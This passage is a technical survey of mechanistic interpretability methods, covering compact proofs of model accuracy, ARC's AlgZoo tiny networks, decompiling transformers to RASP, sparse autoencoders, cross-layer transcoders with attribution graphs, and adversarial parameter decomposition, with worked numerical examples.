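All this evidence consists of measurements, and it is hard to say how much understanding they show. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a score based on mathematical proof. Anyone can prove how accurate a small model is by running it on every input. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with much less computation. A good explanation allows a short proof and a tight bound, meaning one close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the tightness of the bound as a measure of the explanation's accuracy and the shortness of the proof as a measure of its simplicity.

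The test case was a transformer with a single attention head and no MLP layer. It reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 60 gets about 3.4 times as much as 59. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and tried 102 proof strategies on them. Three of the strategies show the trade-off:

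| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about groups of smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy relies on how attention averages its inputs. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences built from the same numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence. The third also relies on the head attending more to larger numbers. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were generally tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely.

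A false explanation cannot inflate the score, because the proof has to hold whether or not the explanation is true. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, who had described different algorithms for networks that combine permutations, such as two ways of reordering five objects. Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful bound from either description. They found structure that both teams had overlooked. Using this structure in their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, three times as fast as checking every input. They could not prove this bound for the other 55%, so their explanation is probably incomplete too, or doesn't apply to all of the networks.

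### Why small errors spoil the bound

Tests such as causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs, measure the average damage done by whatever an explanation leaves out. A proof has to cover the worst possible damage. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small, independent effects, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. They mostly cancel, so their total is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to cover a total of 1 unless it shows that they cancel.

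Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the matrices that determine attention. Replacing the product of the matrices with its single strongest pattern caused only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately would have shortened the proof, but it made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the bound was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a model could have a simple main mechanism and still have no short proof.

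Depth makes this worse, because each layer can magnify errors from the previous layer. If every layer can triple an error, ten layers can multiply it by 59,049. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to automate compact proofs for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The method used a crosscoder, a learned dictionary of features that several layers share, instead of a handwritten explanation. It gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model.

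The actual error of Yip and colleagues' rectangles was 3% to 5%, but the tightest upper bounds they could prove without checking every input were 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency.

### Ten weights, 32 weights, 432 weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge to the field. It contains transformers and recurrent networks (which read their input one item at a time and update a hidden state), each with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC counts a network as explained if somebody can estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. As a practical test, the estimate should be at least as good as one made by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

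One family of networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network in the family has two hidden neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a perfect version that is easy to follow. Its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀) after the first number, and ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) after the second. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. For the list 5, 3, the neurons go from (5, 0) to (0, 2), the scores are −2 and 2, and the network picks the second position.

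The trained network's weights follow the same pattern less precisely, and the network makes about one mistake in 13,000 inputs. ARC calculated this error rate from the weights in a handful of operations, while estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

The next network takes three numbers as input, has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, and ARC's estimate is about as efficient as sampling.

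The next network has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number before the latest one, and another records how much the latest number raised the maximum. The other three also compute maximums, in some cases leaving out one of the numbers. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in the handmade version, so it couldn't show that the trained network uses the same method. ARC wrote that an estimate as good as sampling would be a major research breakthrough for most of the larger models in the collection, including this one.

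ARC could not explain a network with 432 weights to its own standard, although the addition network, which has about 226,000, has been explained almost completely. One reason is that the addition network repeats the same regular pattern in hundreds of neurons, so a short formula covers most of them. ARC's standard also demands more than a good fit, since small unexplained differences can ruin an estimate of the error rate. The standard doesn't require the reasoning to be clear to anyone, and ARC describes its wider programme as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

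### From weights to program code

Explaining the addition network took a great deal of manual work. An alternative is to have software turn a trained network into a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* describes a method that does this for small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose basic operations resemble a transformer's: selecting positions, averaging their contents and changing each position separately.

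The method first rewrites the transformer exactly as a program, with one variable for each path through the network. This works only if a fixed linear operation can replace each normalisation layer. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes every part it can while keeping the program's answers close to the network's. Where possible, it also replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "select the matching token".

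The remaining program has only three lines. It gives every position equal weight, calculates each letter's share of the string and uses the shares as scores. For "abacab", the shares are 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for c, so the answer is a. A one-layer network trained on the same task reduced to an equivalent program. Another program, for strings of nested brackets, has four lines. It counts opening and closing brackets, allows a closing bracket only if another bracket is still open, and lets the string end only when the counts are equal.

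These programs are much more general than most explanations of circuits, because they work for inputs of any length the network can handle. Earlier attempts to recover RASP programs mostly used networks built from such programs, or transformers designed to be easy to translate. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* used transformers trained in the ordinary way.

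The method succeeded only on networks whose learned rule also worked on strings longer than those in training. It decompiled the networks for all eight algorithmic tasks where this happened, and for 9 of 14 artificial languages. It failed on all six remaining tasks and languages, where the networks did not work on longer strings. The researchers argue that those networks probably have no short program. To count as a success, a program had to agree with the network on only 90% of inputs, and the exact version is the one with 16 million lines.

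### The cost in size and generality

The successes come from networks with one narrow job that the researchers knew in advance. This makes it much easier to find an explanation. Nanda and colleagues could look for waves because modular addition is naturally circular, and they could check their explanation against all 12,769 sums. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks a language model performs, and nobody can run it on every possible text. A model with 70 billion weights is also about 300,000 times the size of the addition network.

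The explanations also transfer poorly between networks. Changing how attention works was enough to replace the Clock algorithm with the Pizza algorithm, so an explanation of one network can be wrong for another that performs the same task with perfect accuracy.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* argues that a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple program, because its training data are so varied. A model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have found attention heads in real language models that continue a repeated phrase by looking up what followed it earlier, and the program extracted from a small string-copying network does the same.

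## Splitting activations into sparse features, and tracing them through a substitute model

Researchers have to find the units of meaning in a large language model without knowing in advance what to look for. Their most widely used method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the model's activations and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers hope that these directions are the features the model packs together in superposition.

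A sparse autoencoder leaves the original model unchanged and works even on very large models. But the activation it rebuilds differs from the real one, and nobody knows exactly what the difference contains.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few parts

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, with one number for each dictionary entry. Its decoder turns the strengths back into x̂, an approximation of the activation. The standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as a baseline, computes

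z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the direction of one entry, and b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

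Suppose an activation is (3.1, 3.8, 2.0), b is zero, and the dictionary has these four invented entries. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction, number by number, and adds up the results:

| Entry | Direction | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.9 |
| Negation | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 |
| Sarcasm | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.2 |
| Computer code | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.68 |

If λ is 0.4, subtracting 0.2 from every match and setting any negative result to zero gives the lowest loss. Legal text gets a strength of 4.7, negation gets 1.8, and the other two get zero. The rebuilt activation is (2.82, 3.76, 1.8), which leaves an error of (0.28, 0.04, 0.2). The penalty has removed sarcasm and made the two remaining strengths too low.

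Gao and colleagues avoid the understatement by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths, a rule called TopK. With k = 2, the strengths are 4.9 and 2.0, and the rebuilt activation is (2.94, 3.92, 2.0). The error is now (0.16, −0.12, 0), which is exactly the missing sarcasm entry. The error's squared length is only 0.14% of the activation's, but a later layer that detects sarcasm would fail to do so from the rebuilt activation.

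Neither version rewards entries for being readable. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that directions that mean nothing to people could satisfy the training objective equally well. A person or another model adds labels such as "legal text" afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and guessing what they have in common.

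### The part that stays unexplained

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million entries on one layer of GPT-4, about five sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the real activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power.

The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss from using the rebuilt activations with the increase from setting the layer's activations to zero. Zeroing the activations is so destructive that almost any substitute scores well. If the normal loss were 2 and zeroing raised it to 12, an SAE that raised it to 2.18 would score 98.2%.

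More recent dictionaries still leave a large share of the variance unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a related kind of dictionary on the MLP layers of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 36 layers. The best version had about 1.2 million entries and left 27% of the variance in the layers' outputs unexplained. Doubling the size of the dictionary reduced the unexplained share by only about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the share would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

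Some of the error may remain however large the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues found that their formula for how error falls with dictionary size fit much better when they assumed that part of the error stays constant. They suggest that this part may be noise or structure that a sparse list of directions can't represent. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

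A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining them. For example, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation would make no errors, but it would only list the activations.

### Entries that are too narrow

Larger dictionaries often divide a general concept into many specific ones, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They expected a "say during" feature to be active on all twelve, but each feature in their dictionary was active on only some of them. Features also became narrower as the dictionary grew.

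Feature absorption is a related problem. A dictionary may have one entry for American cities and another for New York. Since the New York entry already accounts for New York, training can make the activations sparser by switching off the general entry when New York appears. Someone who saw that "American city" was inactive might wrongly conclude that the model had not recognised New York as an American city.

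In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using SAEs in practice. SAEs were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations with labelled examples. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites a separate study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which found that SAEs did not outperform standard logistic regression on 113 classification tasks.

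These tests favour probes, because somebody has already named the concept and collected labelled examples of it. SAEs are attractive mainly because they might find concepts nobody thought to look for. But their entries were less useful than probes for detecting familiar concepts, which one wouldn't expect if those entries were the model's own variables.

### Concepts that form curves

An SAE treats each concept as a direction, with a strength that measures how much of the concept is present. The addition network instead stored numbers as positions on circles. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curved shapes for days of the week, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. These shapes affect the model's predictions. For example, when the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for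 Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the predictions changed smoothly too.

Two numbers are enough to specify a position on a flat circle, so an SAE could represent all the days of the week compactly with the same few entries at different strengths. It could also give each day its own entry, which would rebuild the activations well but would not show that Wednesday is next to Thursday.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and found that they generally spread each curve over more entries than its shape requires, with some entries partly redundant. When the curve represented calendar years, for example, most SAEs had some entries that were active for years ending in the same digit and others that carried information about the decade. The entries together preserve the curve's shape, but you can't see it by reading them one at a time.

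This could explain several known problems with SAEs. Many sets of entries can cover the same curve, so two training runs can produce different dictionaries. Strengthening a single entry can push an activation off the curve, which may be why steering a model this way is unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues do not offer a similar explanation for the poor results on classification.

They also tried to reassemble the shapes by grouping entries that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered the shapes for temperature and colour, and revealed an unfamiliar one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They regard the technique as a workaround, because many entries respond to several things and are therefore hard to group correctly.

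### Replacing the layers

Even a perfect SAE would show only which features are present at one point in the network, not how the network computes them from earlier features. A transcoder addresses this by learning to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature detects one direction in the input and writes another to the output.

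Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to the layer they read from and to every later one:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ lists the strengths of the features that read it, and ŷₗ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output. The matrix Dₖₗ contains what the features at layer k write to layer l. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

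Training minimises the squared error of ŷₗ, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features:

λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The sum covers all features in all layers, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of everything feature i writes, and c is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly strong one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features than the L1 penalty does.

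The resulting substitute model keeps the original's attention layers but replaces its MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model. To exclude easy cases, they tested the substitute only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. On average, the CLT left about 11.5% of the MLP layers' outputs unexplained. A CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku left 21.7% unexplained.

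### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

A substitute that agrees with the original half the time can't be relied on to explain any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP layer's output and the transcoder's, and add these differences to the substitute as fixed error terms. If one number in a layer's output is 5.0 and the transcoder produces 4.2, the error term is 0.8. Like Golden's linear maps, the corrected model also keeps the attention shares and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values from the original run.

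The corrected substitute has exactly the same activations and output as the original, but only on this prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error terms would produce the same match even if the transcoder produced nothing.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

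To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the answer. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the value

aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ measures how strongly its output feeds into t. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to a "say Austin" feature. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term −0.3, the total is 2.9. The contributions add up exactly because the researchers have fixed everything else that could vary.

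Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They ignore minus signs and rescale the weights of the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, the shares are 57% for "Texas", 34% for "say a capital" and 9% for the error term. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's influence on the answer, and adding up all the paths from a node gives the node's total influence. They keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500.

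Researchers then group similar features by hand, because a graph may contain several that respond to "Texas" in slightly different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the manual work.

In the final graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group activates a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that works alongside these two steps.

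This description is of the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original and test it by changing the original model's activations. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened too, but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

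The researchers also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas example. Even for those prompts, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

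One common reason for failure is that the graphs don't explain where the model attends. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally". But it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise shows the model copying the letter of the right option, but not how it identified that option as correct.

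Error terms cause other failures because they have no inputs and no readable meaning. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this. This is a serious limitation for safety research, where unusual inputs often matter most.

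The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain the model's output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts normally suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person requires knowing why those "can't answer" features stayed off.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. The direct weights between features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could provide a general account. But because millions of features share the residual stream, many of the large weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues could make sense of the weights when they looked only at features involved in adding two numbers below 100. They found several paths for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending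 in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5.

Later work has reduced some of these problems. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and adds this information to the graphs. Zhuo and colleagues improved the transcoder. Because middle layers are the hardest to imitate, their transcoder gives each token a fixed total of 360 active features and learns during training how to distribute them across layers. It left 27% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32% for their version of the earlier design, which used 452 active features.

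Zhuo and colleagues also measured how much of the influence on the answer in a graph comes from the words of the prompt and how much comes from error terms. On average over 100 prompts, 62% came from the words, up from 59% with the earlier design, and the other 38% came from error terms.

Some substitutes now choose the same next token as the original much more than half the time. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), one for a model with 0.6 billion parameters did so in 98.7% of cases. But that study used its own specialised prompts, whereas Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and left out the easy tokens, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

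### Is the substitute a fair guide to the original?

Šekrst and Geld object that an attribution graph explains the substitute model, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. They compare this to studying a model organism, such as a mouse, to draw conclusions about another species. Comparing outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same ones, like the loop and the formula for adding whole numbers. A CLT has to meet a somewhat stricter standard, since its training compares it with every MLP layer and not just the final answer, but it could still match each layer by different means.

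The best reply, which Šekrst and Geld also give, is that researchers measure the effects of their interventions in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented the computation, its predictions would probably have failed. But the features the researchers suppressed and activated still came from the transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld conclude that the test reduces the problem without removing it.

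Some of the interventions are also weaker tests than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph's direct arrows. They therefore regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the method more broadly by making the same changes in the corrected substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over more layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they rebuilt activations better.

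The cross-layer design may cause some of the mismatch. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each imitate a single layer produce a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The CLT replaces the chain with features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the single-layer transcoders also show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other in turn, which the CLT's graph leaves out. If the original model also has this interaction, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model works.

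Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 open single-layer transcoders with the original model's neurons. They found many features that closely matched one neuron in both what they detect and what they write. In the later layers, these "neuron features" made up about half or more of all feature activity.

The other features matched the original much less closely. For one layer of the open model Gemma 3 4B, the researchers compared how small changes in the input affect the output of the transcoder and of the real MLP layer. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone scored just as high, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05.

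They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each dictionary had a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, and nearly half of those were neuron features. Bhalla and colleagues' work suggests one harmless reason for this instability, which is that different features can cover the same curve. That wouldn't by itself explain why the other features respond so differently from the real layer.

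These results suggest that single neurons are more useful than the usual account of superposition implies. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's most active neurons and added a small learned correction. This substitute predicted the original model's output better than transcoders did, though it reconstructed activations less accurately. So some of a transcoder's advantage in reconstruction may have little to do with the model's behaviour. When neurons are highly active, they are also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but at lower activations they still respond to several unrelated things.

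Transcoders reveal some features that single neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. They found a transcoder feature for 76% of the phrases, but almost no matching neurons. They are not sure that the original model represents all such features.

The evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary and comes from two small models. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, which suggests that these cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the original network. Without them, the graphs would be too long to read.

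## Splitting the weights themselves into simple parts

A transcoder imitates a layer, but the original layer may work differently. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split the original weights into simple parts, called parameter components. A weight matrix is a table of numbers, and its components are tables of the same size that add up to it, entry by entry.

Splitting the weights leaves the neurons, attention heads and non-linear functions unchanged, so any selection of components is a possible set of weights for the same network. A transcoder, by contrast, has much wider layers, so it can carry out computations that the original network could not.

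*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but they can still form one component. Changing that component should change the output when the network uses the fact, and deleting it should make no difference on all other texts.

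There are endless ways to write a table of weights as a sum, and most explain nothing. Splitting a network neuron by neuron is exact, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) deleted weights one at a time and looked at where the predictions changed. It found that single weights in ordinary language models are no easier to interpret than neurons.

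### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets four requirements for a good decomposition:

1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. Only a few components are important for the output on any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the unimportant components, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is simple.

Under the third requirement, components can be important even if their effects cancel out. Suppose component A raises the score of the word "Paris" by 5, component B lowers it by 5, and neither does anything else. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant components at once would let us call both unimportant. But removing only A lowers the score by 5, and removing only B raises it by 5, so both are important and an account of the network's steps has to include them.

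The weaker test would also accept a useless decomposition. For every text in the training data, we could invent a component that produces the network's output on that text, and call it important only for that text. One more component, which we call unimportant everywhere, could make the components add up to the network's weights. Removing everything unimportant would leave the correct output for every text. This is only a lookup table, which we could build without examining the network. The third requirement rules it out, because leaving in some of the components for other texts would make the output wrong.

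The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one text, and another set explains the output on a second text. If the components that appear in only one set are unimportant on the other set's text, the network can run with both sets and still give the right output on both texts. In principle, researchers could keep adding sets until they had an account of the whole model.

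### From whole networks to thin slices

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced the first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It estimated each component's influence using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. It then ran the network with only the k most influential components and adjusted them to bring the output closer to the original. Penalties also kept the components simple and made them add up to the real weights. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors.

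The method was impractical for much larger networks because each component was as big as the entire network. Splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 components would take 280 billion numbers. Users also had to choose k in advance, and the method worked only for a narrow range of values. Gradients are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed all three problems. They used much smaller components and trained a function to predict which ones were important. To check the predictions, they removed random amounts of the components that the function rated unimportant. The method worked on all the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones where the first method had failed.

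Random removal was too lenient for language models because it mostly tests typical combinations, while the third requirement covers every combination. When researchers trained decompositions this way and then searched for damaging combinations, they found some that made the output worse than random guessing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, mostly by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore builds the search into training, a method called adversarial parameter decomposition.

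### A worked example

The method writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ꜀ u꜀ v꜀ᵀ + Δ

Each term u꜀v꜀ᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. It multiplies each entry of the input by the matching entry of v꜀, adds up the products to get a single number, and outputs u꜀ multiplied by that number. Δ is whatever the components miss, so the sum is exact by definition.

Here is an invented example with two components:

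| Piece | First row | Second row | Output for input (3, 3) | Output for input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1: u = (2, 1), v = (1, 1) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | (12, 6) | (8, 4) |
| Component 2: u = (0, 3), v = (1, −1) | 0, 0 | 3, −3 | (0, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Remainder Δ | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.1) |
| Full matrix W | 2, 2 | 4, −1.9 | (12, 6.3) | (8, 10.1) |

Component 2 detects a difference between the two inputs. For (3, 3) there is no difference, so we can remove any amount of the component without changing the output. For (3, 1), removing half of it changes the output from (8, 10.1) to (8, 7.1). Whether this change matters depends on the later layers, which may not use the second number.

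A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while a rank-one component takes only 1,536 numbers to store. The method can split a matrix into more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that the network keeps in superposition.

A separate network, the causal importance function, reads the model's activations and gives every component a value g between 0 and 1 at each position. A value of 1 means that the component has to stay, and 0 means that any amount of it can go. The amount that stays is the mask

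m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.4, anything from 0.4 to 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the output shouldn't depend on it.

During training, the method chooses r in two ways: at random, and by a search that repeatedly adjusts r in the direction that makes the masked model's predictions differ most from the original's.

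The search has to be limited because unused mechanisms can still add a little noise to the output, and an unlimited search could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. This kind of worst case also spoiled the compact proofs. The researchers therefore reuse the same values of r on many different texts, so that the search finds systematic faults instead.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

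| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Difference from the original's predictions when the search chooses r | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | The same difference when r is random | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of gᵖ over all components, averaged over positions | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | An extra charge for components that are often important | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

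The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance term closer to a simple count of important components.

The frequency term is needed because even a rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs. If s is the sum of gᵖ for one component over a batch of text, the term adds a penalty of s · log₂(1 + s), divided by the number of positions. Before that division, the penalty is about 25.4 for one component that is fully important at eight positions, but about 18.6 in total for two components that are each fully important at four of those positions. The importance term alone would be 8 in both cases, so it would not favor separating the jobs. The researchers aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, and they regard finding a principled one as an open problem.

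### Ten thousand components in a small language model

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the embedding and unembedding.

They started with 38,912 components, and 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 are important at any one position, about nine per matrix. Representing one of these matrices in full normally takes 768 rank-one pieces.

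Many components have recognisable roles. One in the second attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but". To compare components with transcoder features, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activated the same component or feature, plus one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, the components scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders.

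The method also works on attention layers, which transcoders do not decompose. Like many language models, this one has an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token. The decomposition traced much of this behaviour to one component in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, both important at nearly every position. The two components and the behaviour are spread over several heads, so someone who studied the heads one at a time would have missed that they share a mechanism. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query components had very little effect.

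Transcoder features tend to split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, but this method did not have that problem. When the researchers varied the number of available components from half the original to four times as many, the number used after training stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders used nearly all the entries they were given.

### How much of the model the components reproduce

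The researchers ran the model with its weights rebuilt from the components, without the remainder, and measured its loss on new text. They also reported "pretraining compute recovered", the share of the original training compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Components kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
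| Random amounts of the unimportant ones | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The percentages fall much faster than the loss rises, because models improve slowly late in training. A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means the model typically gives the right token about four fifths as much probability as before.

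For comparison, Gao and colleagues' SAE recovered about 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Replacing every attention and MLP matrix at once should be harder, but the model here is far smaller, so the comparison is only rough.

The low scores for the important components alone are partly deliberate. The researchers say they could easily make these scores almost perfect by training for them directly. But the components could then score well in much the same way as the lookup table, without capturing any more of the model's real computation.

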